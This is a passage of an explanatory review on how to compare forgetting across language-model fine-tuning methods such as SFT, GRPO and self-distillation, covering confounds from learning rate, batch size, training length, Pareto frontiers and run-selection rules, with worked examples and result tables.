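# Confounds in comparing how much different fine-tuning methods forget

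## What does it mean to say that one fine-tuning method forgets less than another?

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which determine how much probability it gives to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers first set the weights by pretraining the model on a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on far smaller sets of examples, so that it can, for example, answer questions instead of continuing them, handle chemistry problems, or call a company's software. Fine-tuning changes weights that the model's older behaviour also depends on. When that behaviour gets worse, researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting if the loss is severe.

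Many studies rank fine-tuning methods by how much each one makes a model forget. The reliability of such a ranking depends on how well the study measures forgetting and how carefully it keeps everything else equal.

The most familiar kind of forgetting is the loss of abilities such as arithmetic, programming, factual knowledge and following instructions. A model can also lose its tendency to refuse requests that developers trained it to decline. Safety researchers often report the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) includes two safety datasets in its tests of forgetting because fine-tuning often erodes safety behaviour.

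Persona traits, meaning an assistant's trained honesty, values, tone and account of what it is, can also change while its refusals stay the same. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training models after pretraining, gives an example with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Asked where to buy steroids, the original replies "I can't help with that." A version with a sarcastic persona jokes about the user becoming the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and a poetic one talks about rivers carving stone. All three refuse, so a test that counts refusals would give them the same score.

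### The methods and what they train on

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given example answers. For a question x and an example answer y*, training lowers the quantity

loss = − Σₜ log π(y*ₜ | x, y*₍<ₜ₎)

where π is the probability that the model gives to the t-th token of the example answer, having read the question and the earlier tokens of that same answer. People write the example answers, or another model does. Either way the training is off-policy: the model learns from text that came from some source other than its current self.

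Reinforcement learning needs prompts and a way to score the model's answers, but no example answers. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose the model writes five answers to an arithmetic problem and two are right, giving rewards of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each right answer a weight of about +1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. The update then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all five are wrong, each scores the average, so GRPO reinforces none of them. This training is on-policy, meaning the model learns from answers it currently produces.

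Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It rewards the model for increasing the probability of the preferred answer more than that of the rejected one, relative to a frozen copy of the original model. The pairs usually exist before training starts and often come from other models, so Lambert classes DPO as off-policy by default.

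Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), described in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), starts from a fixed set of example answers, as SFT does, but uses two copies of the model. The student gets only the question and generates its own answer. The teacher gets the question, the example answer and a request to respond in its own words. At every token of the student's answer, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. SDFT counts as on-policy, even though it starts from somebody else's answers, because the student trains on its own answers rather than copying the examples.

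LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, determines which numbers training can change, and it can be combined with any of the methods above. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices whose product is added to them. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which has nearly 17 million numbers, a LoRA of rank 16 trains one matrix of 4,096 by 16 and another of 16 by 4,096, which together have about 131,000 numbers, less than one per cent of the original. A comparison loosely described as "LoRA versus SFT" is usually between SFT with LoRA and SFT of all the weights.

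### The settings of a run

All of these methods train the model through repeated updates. In each update, the software takes a batch of examples, computes how the loss would change with each weight, and shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss. The batch size is the number of examples used for one update, and the learning rate scales the size of the shift. Fine-tuning normally uses a much smaller learning rate than pretraining. Lambert cites OLMo 2, an open model trained with a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. An epoch is one pass over the training data, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during the run. A run's recipe is all of its training settings: the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs, and optimizer, which is the algorithm that determines the weight shifts from the computed changes.

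These settings depend on each other, so training every model for two epochs doesn't ensure that they all get the same number of updates. Chen and colleagues trained on 13,000 instruction-following examples with a batch size of 128, so two epochs came to roughly 200 updates. With a batch size of 16, two epochs would come to more than 1,600 updates, each based on an eighth as many examples.

### Gain and drop

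Two numbers summarise a run. The first is the new-task gain, accuracy on the new task after fine-tuning minus accuracy before it, in percentage points:

gain = A_new(after) − A_new(before)

A model that solves 42 per cent of a set of tool-use problems before training and 60 per cent afterwards has a gain of 18 points. This number is noisy when the test set is small. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) note in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that one common tool-use test has only 97 released examples, so a single problem is worth about one point.

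The second number, the drop, is the usual measure of forgetting. For M tests of earlier abilities it is the average accuracy before fine-tuning minus the average after it:

drop = (1/M) Σⱼ [Aⱼ(before) − Aⱼ(after)]

An invented model is given five such tests. Before training, it scores 70, 62, 55 and 80 on four tests of ability and refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests on the fifth. After training, the scores are 68, 62, 51, 80 and 64. The losses are 2, 0, 4, 0 and 26 points, and the drop is their average, 6.4. This is small compared with the change in the harmful compliance rate, which has risen from 10 to 36 per cent. The drop is negative when earlier abilities improve on average. Some authors reverse the sign. Joshi and colleagues subtract the earlier accuracy from the later one, and would write −6.4 for this model.

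The drop also depends on which tests go into the average. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) uses six benchmarks, none of which tests refusals. Chen and colleagues use five for each new task, and Joshi and colleagues use nine categories, with two on safety in each case. A 5-point drop in one of these studies therefore does not measure the same thing as a 5-point drop in another, even for the same model.

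A lower score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost an ability. *RL's Razor* cautions that benchmark scores can reflect both real loss and superficial effects such as format mismatch, where a model still knows the answer but no longer gives it in the form the scoring program expects. "Forgetting" in this literature mostly means a fall in measured performance, whatever the cause.

### What else differs between the runs

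A confound is anything besides the method that differs between the compared runs and itself changes the drop. If the method were the only difference, the researcher could attribute any gap in drop to it. Fine-tuning comparisons rarely come close to this, because a method's name does not specify a single treatment. Each method also comes with a recipe, a source of data and an amount of learning.

Part of the difference does come from the methods themselves. Chen and colleagues list three ways GRPO differs from SFT. It trains on the model's own current answers, its objective typically includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and it weights each answer by an estimate of how good it is compared with the others. So even a perfectly controlled comparison would change all three at once, and a difference in the measured drop would not be enough to tell which of them mattered.

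The definitions of SFT and reinforcement learning don't fix the training recipe. In *RL's Razor*, the SFT runs on language models used learning rates from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵, four batch sizes, two learning rate schedules, and one or two epochs. The reinforcement learning runs used learning rates up to 5 × 10⁻⁵, one schedule, one epoch, and one or two passes over each batch of sampled answers. The listed values allow 80 combinations for SFT and ten for reinforcement learning. This is a much wider search than using one recipe per method, but it is still unequal, and when a researcher keeps only the best runs, the method with more combinations tried has more chances to look good.

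Data sources differ just as much. For its mathematics task, the same study had final answers but no worked reasoning for SFT to imitate, so it used DeepSeek R1, a much larger reasoning model, to generate up to 16 responses per question and kept one that reached the right result. It did the same for the science task with OpenAI's GPT-4o. SFT on such data teaches a small model the vocabulary, length and layout of another model's prose along with the mathematics. The GRPO run it is compared with doesn't train on that prose. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) examines whether fitting a teacher's style can cause forgetting on its own, even if every example answer is correct.

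The data source is a confound here because SFT can learn from the model's own answers as well as from outside ones. GRPO must train on the model's own answers, so its data source is part of the method. Chen and colleagues also run a variant called Self-SFT, in which the original model writes the answers and the researchers keep the correct ones. Self-SFT uses the ordinary SFT loss, on text close to what the model would say anyway. A result for SFT on R1's answers therefore applies to that combination of method and data, and extending it to SFT in general takes further argument.

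Finally, runs differ in how much they learn. Joshi and colleagues observe that a model trained at a learning rate of zero learns nothing and forgets nothing. A method that learns little may therefore forget little without being any better at protecting old abilities. For the same reason, they chose new tasks on which their starting models scored far below the maximum, because any method could seem to preserve everything if the model had no room to improve.

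### Two questions under one name

The question of which method forgets less can be about the methods as people usually run them, in which case the recipe is part of what the researcher is testing. Someone who offers fine-tuning to customers and expects them to keep the default settings has good reason to ask this. Answering it means running each method with the settings its users would choose, without trying to equalize the gains. Joshi and colleagues report that some earlier studies used one fixed recipe throughout and others chose the learning rate by the new-task score. Both practices fit this question better than any other. The answer can go out of date when practice changes.

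It can also mean that one method forgets less than the other when both have learned the same amount. This comparison is about how much a method must forget to learn a given amount. It is the one that matters for explanations of forgetting, such as the claim that SFT forgets because its answers come from outside the model.

A method can forget less than another at their usual settings without forgetting less at equal learning. Suppose that at the usual settings, SFT gains 20 points on the new task and drops 12 on earlier ones, while GRPO gains 14 and drops 3. GRPO forgets less in this comparison. A researcher then repeats the SFT run with a smaller learning rate, so that it also gains 14. If SFT now drops 9, GRPO still forgets less at equal learning. If SFT drops 3, the whole gap came from its extra six points of gain and the settings that produced them. The original two runs are the same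 in both cases, so we can't tell from them which is true. Papers often take a gap between usual recipes as evidence of an inherent difference between the methods.

Three checks can help separate the questions. One is to match recipes, giving each method the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. But the same number of epochs can mean very different amounts of training. In *RL's Razor*, one epoch of GRPO processed 64 sampled answers for every prompt, while one epoch of SFT processed one.

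Another approach is to match gains by training each method many times with different settings and comparing runs that have learned equally much. The usual tool is the Pareto frontier, the runs of a method that no other run of that method beats on both gain and drop. Researchers can't set the gain directly and have to search for settings that produce it, so the comparison depends on how thoroughly they searched for each method.

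The remaining check is to compare the methods at equal divergence from the original model, usually with KL divergence, which measures how differently two models distribute probability over answers. If the model then forgets equally much under both methods, knowing which method was used doesn't help predict the drop once the divergence is known. One method might still have a real advantage, because it could protect old abilities by reaching the same gain with less divergence, and a comparison at equal divergence would hide that.

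## How do learning rate, batch size and training length change what is forgotten?

Two SFT runs can start from the same model, use the same example answers and still end with very different drops. The learning rate, the batch size and the number of epochs determine how many updates there are, how large each one is and how reliably it points in a useful direction. In plain gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm, one update is

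new weights = old weights − η · g

where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient, a list of numbers that records how the loss would change with each weight, averaged over the batch. Doubling η doubles the step. Doubling the batch size makes g a steadier estimate, because the peculiarities of single examples partly cancel.

### Why equal epochs and equal rates are not equal training

With 3,200 training examples, one epoch is 200 updates at batch size 16 and 25 at batch size 128. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ in both runs, the rates add up to 0.002 in the small-batch run and 0.00025 in the large-batch run. This sum roughly measures how far training can move the weights. The large-batch run would need eight epochs, or a rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵, to reach the same sum. Even then the runs would differ, because a gradient from 16 examples is about 2.8 times (√8) as noisy as one from 128.

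The learning rate schedule also changes the sum of the learning rates over all training steps. Most recipes raise the rate from near zero to its peak during a warm-up, then lower it along a cosine curve. A rate that falls to zero this way averages half its peak, so a constant schedule with the same peak and number of steps gives roughly twice the sum.

Using the same learning rate η for two methods doesn't give them the same step either, because η multiplies whatever gradient each method produces. The SFT gradient raises the probability of every token in the example answer, whereas GRPO's raises the probability of some answers and lowers that of others, so parts of it can cancel. AdamW, the most common optimizer for language models, removes part of this difference by dividing each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so every weight moves by roughly η per update, whatever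 the gradient's size. But AdamW doesn't make successive updates point in the same direction, and updates whose direction varies from batch to batch largely cancel instead of adding up.

Researchers use very different learning rates for different methods. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used 2 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT, 10⁻⁶ for GRPO and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO. LoRA usually uses far higher rates, which apply to the small matrices it adds. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) searched from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻¹ for LoRA and from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ for the other methods. Using a single rate for every method would look fair, but some methods would barely train.

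Zhu and colleagues also report a small test of batch size, using their own method, proximal SFT (PSFT). PSFT works like SFT, but once a token's probability has risen more than 28 per cent above its value in a recent copy of the model, training stops pushing it up until the copy is refreshed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked mathematics solutions at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, with batches of 32 and then of 16, which doubled the number of updates. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 19.4 to 21.6 per cent. The score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, fell from 73.0 to 69.3. Halving the batch size at a fixed learning rate thus had much the same effect as one would expect from raising the rate. However, the smaller batches also doubled the number of updates between refreshes of the copy,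 so the test doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of batch size.

### Lower rates at a similar amount of learning

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, varied only the learning rate in their SFT recipe. One task, MedCalc, has about 10,100 training examples in which the model reads a patient note and calculates a clinical score. They trained for 20 epochs at batch size 16, kept the checkpoint with the best MedCalc accuracy, and measured its general ability as the average of its scores on IFEval, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programs). They left out any test on which the starting model scored below 50 per cent, so Gemma's average covers only IFEval and GSM8K.

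| Model | MedCalc, rate 10⁻⁶ | MedCalc, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | General ability, rate 10⁻⁶ | General ability, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |
| Average | 53.4 | 55.8 | 69.2 | 38.1 |

On average, the higher learning rate raised MedCalc scores by 2.4 points and lowered general ability scores by 31 points. Gemma's MedCalc score did not improve, but Qwen2.5-3B's rose by five points, so someone who cares only about MedCalc would have a reason to choose the higher rate. Lin and colleagues also say that small learning rates reduce forgetting but don't always eliminate it.

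Training length is probably part of the reason that 5 × 10⁻⁶ did so much damage, even though OLMo 2's developers used a higher peak rate, 10⁻⁵, for SFT. Twenty epochs of MedCalc come to about 12,600 updates, while the instruction-following runs of Chen and colleagues had about 200. The long training also helped the low rate of 10⁻⁶ catch up, since Gemma reached its best MedCalc score at that rate only around epoch 12. Whether a rate is high or low therefore depends on the number of updates.

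The size of the effect also depended on the tests and the example answers. When Lin and colleagues measured general ability with multiple-choice questions instead, the damage at 5 × 10⁻⁶ was smaller. They suggest this is because choosing an option is easier than writing a long solution. A study that relies on multiple-choice tests could therefore conclude that the learning rate hardly matters. On a shopping task, where the model judges how well a product matches a search query, 5 × 10⁻⁶ worked about as well as 10⁻⁶ if the example answers contained only a label and no reasoning. Too low a rate can also limit learning. When Lin and colleagues trained a programming model on mathematics, 5 × 10⁻⁶ gave the best balance, and 5 × 10⁻⁷ held back improvement on the new task.

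Their theoretical analysis gives an upper bound on the damage:

rise in loss on earlier tasks ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

Here Δ is the improvement on the new task that training must achieve, λ is the effective step size, between 0 and 1, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. A lower learning rate reduces λ, which shrinks k₂Δ²λ but not k₁Δ. If forgetting roughly follows the bound, part of it comes from how much the model learns and would remain however small the steps. But the bound is only an upper limit, and actual forgetting could be well below it.

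The MedCalc runs at the two rates didn't learn exactly the same amount. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) compared runs at the same loss on the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned four models of about one billion weights each on a dataset of assistant conversations at a range of learning rates, holding each rate constant after warm-up so that the schedule could not confound the result. Every model lost some ability on six general tests. At any given training loss, checkpoints from high-rate runs scored lower on these tests than those from low-rate runs.

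To find out why, they recorded the internal activations of the original and fine-tuned models, found the main directions along which each model's activations vary, and measured the average angle between the two sets of directions. Identical models have an angle of zero. At equal training loss, higher learning rates produced larger angles, meaning the internal features had rotated further from the original.

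Longer steps rotate the features more for the same reduction in loss. Rofin and colleagues measured the loss and the rotation at points along the path from the old weights to the new ones in a single update. As the step gets longer, the angle grows roughly in proportion, but each further increase lowers the loss by less. Suppose a small step lowers the loss by 0.10 and rotates the features by 0.01 radians, and a step twice as long lowers the loss by 0.15 and rotates them by 0.02. Lowering the loss by 0.30 then takes three small steps, with 0.03 radians of rotation, or two long ones, with 0.04. This difference builds up over hundreds of updates. In the experiments, most of the rotation happened early in fine-tuning, and the runs with different learning rates had already separated by then. In a toy linear network, large steps similarly erased pretrained features that the new task did not need,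 while small steps largely kept them. Both results concern equal loss, which is close to equal gain but not identical, and the language models were small.

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared learning rates by training every run to the same loss on the new data. They pretrained very small models, with 6 million weights, on English until the loss reached 3.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 4 per cent for the correct next token. They then fine-tuned each model on Spanish until its Spanish loss also reached 3.2. For a given starting model, only the learning rate and the resulting number of updates differed between runs. Lower learning rates caused less forgetting, but only down to a certain point. Below that point, the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates stayed constant, so halving the rate doubled the length of training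 without reducing forgetting further. This would be expected if forgetting has a part like k₁Δ that does not depend on step size.

Marek and colleagues also avoided the trade-off between speed and forgetting by mixing replay text, a sample of the kind of text the model had already learned, into the training batches. With replay, models trained at high learning rates reached the Spanish target quickly and forgot little. So the effect of a learning rate depends on what else is in the training objective.

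Forgetting also depends on how the starting model was pretrained. Marek and colleagues found that models pretrained at higher learning rates forgot less during fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues argue that lowering the learning rate late in pretraining makes a model forget more when it is fine-tuned, because it leaves the model in a region where the loss curves more sharply. The same SFT recipe can therefore cause more forgetting in one base model than in another.

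### How a lower rate changed one method comparison

The comparison between PSFT and SFT shows how much of a gap between methods can come from the learning rate. In their main results on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Zhu and colleagues compared PSFT with SFT at 2 × 10⁻⁵, but they also reran SFT at a quarter of that rate. The scores below are percentages.

| Run | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | TruthfulQA | IFEval |
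|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.25 | 8.75 | 66.10 | 73.94 |
| SFT, rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 22.08 | 23.02 | 63.14 | 54.42 |
| SFT, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 21.25 | 22.50 | 66.54 | 68.87 |
| PSFT, rate 10⁻⁶ | 19.38 | 21.98 | 67.16 | 73.03 |
| PSFT, rate 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 22.50 | 22.92 | 66.63 | 71.32 |

The lower SFT learning rate kept 14.5 more points on IFEval and removed the loss on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. It lowered the score on each AIME test by less than one point. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 0.83-point difference there is a quarter of a problem.

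PSFT at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ scored 16.9 points higher on IFEval than SFT at 2 × 10⁻⁵, with nearly the same AIME scores. Its lead over SFT at 5 × 10⁻⁶ was 2.5 points, with slightly higher AIME scores. Most of the original gap therefore came from the choice of SFT learning rate. Joshi and colleagues sweep learning rates in their own comparisons to deal with this problem.

### When a low rate is the worse choice

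In a short run, a low learning rate can lead to both less learning and a larger drop in instruction following. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning from a larger model, using a batch size of 256, so one epoch was 80 updates. After one epoch, the IFEval score had fallen from 64.2 to 54.3 at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and to 40.5 at 10⁻⁵. The low-rate run had also learned less mathematics. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 14.7 to 28.7 per cent, compared with 44.3 per cent at the higher rate. A second epoch at the low rate raised IFEval by only about one point.

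Ren and colleagues explain this with a dip and a recovery. When they trained for eight epochs at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the IFEval score fell from 64.2 to 35.6 after 20 updates, then rose to 58.2 after 80 and 68.4 after 640, averaged over three runs. After 20 updates, the average response to an IFEval prompt had grown from 3,700 tokens to 28,300. The model had started to reason at length but could not yet use that reasoning to reach an answer. By the end, responses were back to 3,800 tokens. Much of the dip was therefore probably a failure to finish answers rather than a loss of ability.

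Summing the learning rates over all updates supports this account. If the one-epoch runs followed the study's usual schedule, with warm-up over the first tenth of the updates and cosine decay afterwards, the sum for the low-rate run is about 0.0004. The eight-epoch run passed that sum between updates 20 and 40, when its IFEval score was between 36 and 45, a range that includes the low-rate run's 40.5. For the one-epoch run at 5 × 10⁻⁵, the sum is about 0.002. The eight-epoch run passed that sum between updates 40 and 80, when it scored between 45 and 58, and the one-epoch run scored 54.3. The low-rate run therefore seems to have stopped in the middle of the dip. A study that compared methods after one epoch would have counted the dip as forgetting caused by SFT.

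Longer training doesn't always reverse forgetting. At a constant rate of 10⁻⁴ for 16 epochs, scores fell across most tests, including mathematics. Refusals did not recover even at the standard settings, where the harmful compliance rate rose from 20.0 to 53.7 per cent over the eight epochs. Ren and colleagues deliberately started from models without instruction training, so it is also unclear whether IFEval scores would recover in a model that already has it. Zhu and colleagues' SFT run at 2 × 10⁻⁵ still had a 20-point loss on IFEval after about 700 steps. But their model was also half the size, and Ren and colleagues found weaker recovery in smaller models, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of instruction training.

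Prashant and colleagues also object that low learning rates can leave the new task half learned. They tested this on TOFU, a dataset of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Because the facts are invented, the model must learn names and details to which it initially gives low probability. For the low-rate SFT baseline, they chose the largest fixed rate that kept average forgetting below 2 points on validation data. With that rate, Qwen3-4B had a gain of 12.3 points and a drop of 1.5. With the rate chosen for the best new-task score, it had a gain of 30.0 and a drop of 9.6. For Llama 3 8B, the same change of rate increased the gain from 16.7 to 30.5 and the drop from 1.4 to 9.0.

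This conflicts with Lin and colleagues' results less than it seems to. The TOFU runs were limited to five epochs, or at most about 1,100 updates, compared with roughly 12,600 on MedCalc. The tasks also differ, since Lin and colleagues found that their models already predicted most tokens in the MedCalc answers with high confidence, which can't be true of invented biographies. More updates might have closed part of the gap on TOFU, but we can't tell from runs limited to five epochs.

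Their own solution, FINCH, changes the rate during the run. It rests on a bound for a single update:

forgetting in one update ≤ C₁ · η · √L + C₂ · η² · L

where L is the current loss on the batch and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The square root appears because the gradient of the SFT loss can't exceed a constant times √L. High-loss batches, which are most common early in training, therefore allow the most damage per update, and early training is also when Rofin and colleagues saw most of the rotation. FINCH sets η to a base rate divided by √L, using a running average of the loss and a cap of 5 × 10⁻⁵. With a base rate of 10⁻⁵, a loss of 4 gives a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and a loss of 0.25 gives 2 × 10⁻⁵.

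On TOFU, FINCH gave Qwen3-4B a gain of 29.8 points and a drop of −0.1, and Llama 3 8B a gain of 31.5 and a drop of 1.2. Across six model-task combinations, its drops total 3.9 points, against 61.9 for ordinary SFT. This is strong evidence that the timing of large steps matters, not only the average learning rate. However, the proof covers plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW. Prashant and colleagues also tried capping gradient size, but tightening the cap a hundredfold lowered Qwen3-4B's drop only from 9.6 to 8.3, probably because AdamW rescales small gradients anyway.

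### What a comparison can hold equal

Researchers can match the amount of training in two runs by epochs, updates, prompts, tokens or compute, but matching one usually leaves others unequal, even within a single method. Ren and colleagues ran SFT on Qwen3-14B-Base three times with 640 updates each.

| Examples | Batch size | Epochs | Examples processed | AIME 2024 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
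| 20,480 | 256 | 8 | 163,840 | 66.0 | 68.9 |
| 2,560 | 32 | 8 | 20,480 | 61.7 | 63.4 |
| 20,480 | 32 | 1 | 20,480 | 48.0 | 59.8 |

The original model scored 64.2 on IFEval, and runs with the same number of updates scored from 4.7 points above that to 4.4 points below it. The two runs with batch size 32 processed the same number of examples, and the one that repeated a small set eight times scored higher on both tests than the one that made a single pass over a large set.

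The mismatches are larger between different methods. With 1,000 prompts, answers of 500 tokens and eight sampled answers per prompt, one epoch of GRPO trains on four million answer tokens and one epoch of SFT on half a million. Eight epochs of SFT would match the token count, but they would repeat the same 1,000 answers eight times, while GRPO would train on 8,000 different ones. Compute is even harder to match, because GRPO generates answers during the run, while SFT answers are often generated beforehand, and comparisons can easily leave out the compute used to generate them.

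Ren and colleagues carefully tried to match training conditions when comparing SFT with GRPO. Both methods started from Qwen3-14B-Base and used the same pool of prompts, a batch size of 256, the same maximum answer length and 640 updates. SFT reached 66.0 per cent on AIME 2024 and 95.1 on MATH500, a broader set of mathematics problems. GRPO reached 19.7 and 86.6 with a formatting reward for correct answers only, and 17.0 and 86.0 with a formatting reward for every answer. On IFEval, SFT scored 68.9 and the two GRPO versions scored 65.9 and 69.7.

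The methods still had different training signals, since SFT had complete worked solutions from a larger model and GRPO had only rewards for its own attempts. The number of generated tokens and the total compute were also unequal, and GRPO's results depended on the reward design. For these reasons, Ren and colleagues don't claim that SFT is better in general. SFT also learned much more, gaining 51 points on AIME 2024 while GRPO gained at most 5. The similar IFEval scores therefore don't show which method would forget less if both had learned the same amount.

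## How can methods be compared at equal gains on the new task?

Ren and colleagues matched prompts, batch size and updates across methods, but the gains were still very unequal. Researchers can't set the gain directly, so to compare methods at equal gains they need to run each method many times with different training recipes.

### Building a Pareto frontier

Shenfeld and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO this way in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on three new tasks: mathematics, science questions and tool use. They built the trade-off curves in five steps.

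1. They trained dozens of models under a range of recipes.
2. They scored every model on the new task. In mathematics and science only the final answer counted. For tool use, they extracted the software calls from the model's output and matched them against the correct ones.
3. They scored the same models on six benchmarks of earlier abilities.
4. They kept the runs within 2 accuracy points of the Pareto frontier and discarded the rest.
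5. They fitted an exponential function, a curve that bends more and more steeply, to the remaining runs.

Suppose method A has five runs, with invented gains and drops of (10, 1), (15, 9), (19, 4), (20, 3) and (24, 12). The run at (20, 3) gained more and dropped less than the runs at (15, 9) and (19, 4). No run beats (10, 1), (20, 3) or (24, 12) on both numbers, so those three form the frontier. The 2-point filter also keeps (19, 4), which is one point away from (20, 3) on each number, but removes (15, 9). The curve is then fitted to four points, including one that is not on the frontier. To compare A with another method, a reader picks a gain that both have reached and compares the drops on the two curves at that gain.

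The filter removes the evidence of how easy a good run is to find, so a frontier shows what a method can achieve after a thorough search, not what an ordinary user will get. Two methods' frontiers can coincide even if nine of the first method's ten runs lie near its frontier and only eight of the second's 80 do. Someone who can train only once would do much better with the first method. This matters in practice because Joshi and colleagues found that SDFT tolerates a wider range of learning rates than SFT does.

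The filter also favours lucky runs. Runs with the same recipe but different random seeds get slightly different scores, and those that happen to score well are more likely to fall near the frontier. The protocol plots the same scores it uses to filter runs, so the curve partly reflects this luck. A band of 2 points is also wide compared with the differences in careful comparisons, which are often 1 to 3 points.

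The exponential curve assumes that forgetting grows smoothly with gain, which may be wrong if forgetting stays near zero up to some learning rate and then jumps. For example, if runs show drops of about 1 point up to a gain of 20 and a drop of 15 points at a gain of 21, a smooth curve would overstate the drop at gains a little below 20 and understate it at 21. The curve also covers gains with no runs, and a single line doesn't show how much the result would change with other seeds. *RL's Razor* plots runs alongside its curves, which at least makes the gaps easier to spot.

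### Choosing one run per method

Many papers report a table with one row per method, so the researchers must pick a single run for each. Most often they take the run with the best score on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues, when they introduced SDFT, swept the settings of each baseline (the methods they compared SDFT with) and reported the model with the highest validation score on the new task. This is ordinary practice when only the new task matters, but it ignores the drop and tends to select recipes that gain slightly more on the new task, however much they harm earlier abilities.

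Joshi and colleagues propose two rules that take the drop into account. Write λ for a recipe, and let "arg max" mean the recipe that makes the expression after it as large as possible. Their main rule maximises what they call joint utility:

λ* = arg max [gain(λ) − drop(λ)]

The alternative sets a forgetting budget ε, the largest drop that the user will accept, and maximises the gain within it:

λ* = arg max gain(λ), among recipes with drop(λ) ≤ ε

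They apply either rule to each method separately, using validation questions to choose the recipe and different test questions to report the result.

The choice of rule can change which method looks better. In this invented example, method A has its three frontier runs from above, and method B has three runs with gains and drops of (8, 0), (18, 2) and (22, 4).

| Selection rule | Run chosen for A | Run chosen for B | Apparent result |
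|---|---|---|---|
| Highest gain | (24, 12) | (22, 4) | B forgets a third as much |
| Highest gain minus drop | (20, 3), utility 17 | (22, 4), utility 18 | B is ahead by 1 point |
| Highest gain with a drop of at most 3 | (20, 3) | (18, 2) | A learns 2 points more |

No run of either method beats a run of the other on both gain and drop. At a gain of 20, A's drop is 3, and a straight line between B's two nearest runs also gives 3. At a gain of 22, B's drop is 4, and the same calculation for A gives 7.5. B therefore forgets less, but only at high gains. Choosing runs by gain alone makes A appear to forget three times as much as B, a gap of 8 points, but an estimated 4.5 of those points come from A's two extra points of gain.

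The result of a fixed-budget comparison can depend on exactly where the limit is set. In the example, A's gain is 2 points higher than B's at a budget of 1 point, B's is 8 higher at a budget of 2, A's is 2 higher at a budget of 3, and B's is 2 higher at a budget of 4. Real runs can be almost as sensitive. Joshi and colleagues found that raising the budget from 2 to 3 points on US bar exam questions increased SDFT's best gain from 8.6 to 18.5, while SFT's stayed at 7.3. Reporting results at several budgets, as they do, is much safer than reporting them at one.

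Joint utility avoids a sharp limit but requires choosing how much weight to give the drop relative to the gain. Gain minus drop counts one point on the new task as equal to one point of average drop across all the earlier abilities. With nine categories in the average, a 27-point fall in refusals alone lowers utility by 3 points, so a recipe that causes this fall but gains 4 points on tool use still counts as an improvement. A developer who cares more about keeping old behaviour could subtract twice the drop instead, which makes A and B tie at 14 in the invented example. No weight is correct in general, which is a reason to publish all the runs so that readers can apply their own.

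The same selection rule should apply to every row. Prashant and colleagues chose most of the baselines for their FINCH comparison by the best new-task score, but applied the 2-point forgetting limit described earlier to low-rate SFT. This was sensible, because earlier work on low rates gave no general rule for picking one. Still, the low-rate row isn't directly comparable with the rows chosen by new-task score, and its much smaller gain on TOFU is partly a result of the limit.

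The same table includes two methods with equal gains, so their forgetting can be compared without adjustment. On Qwen3-4B, ordinary SFT and SFT with a penalty for moving the weights from their original values both gained 30.0 points. Earlier abilities dropped by 9.6 points with ordinary SFT and 5.4 with the penalty. Another method, which leaves the hardest tokens out of training, gained 0.3 points and improved earlier abilities by 0.6, which is close to not training at all. Prashant and colleagues note that a looser cutoff let this method learn more but brought its forgetting close to that of SFT.

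### How many runs each method gets

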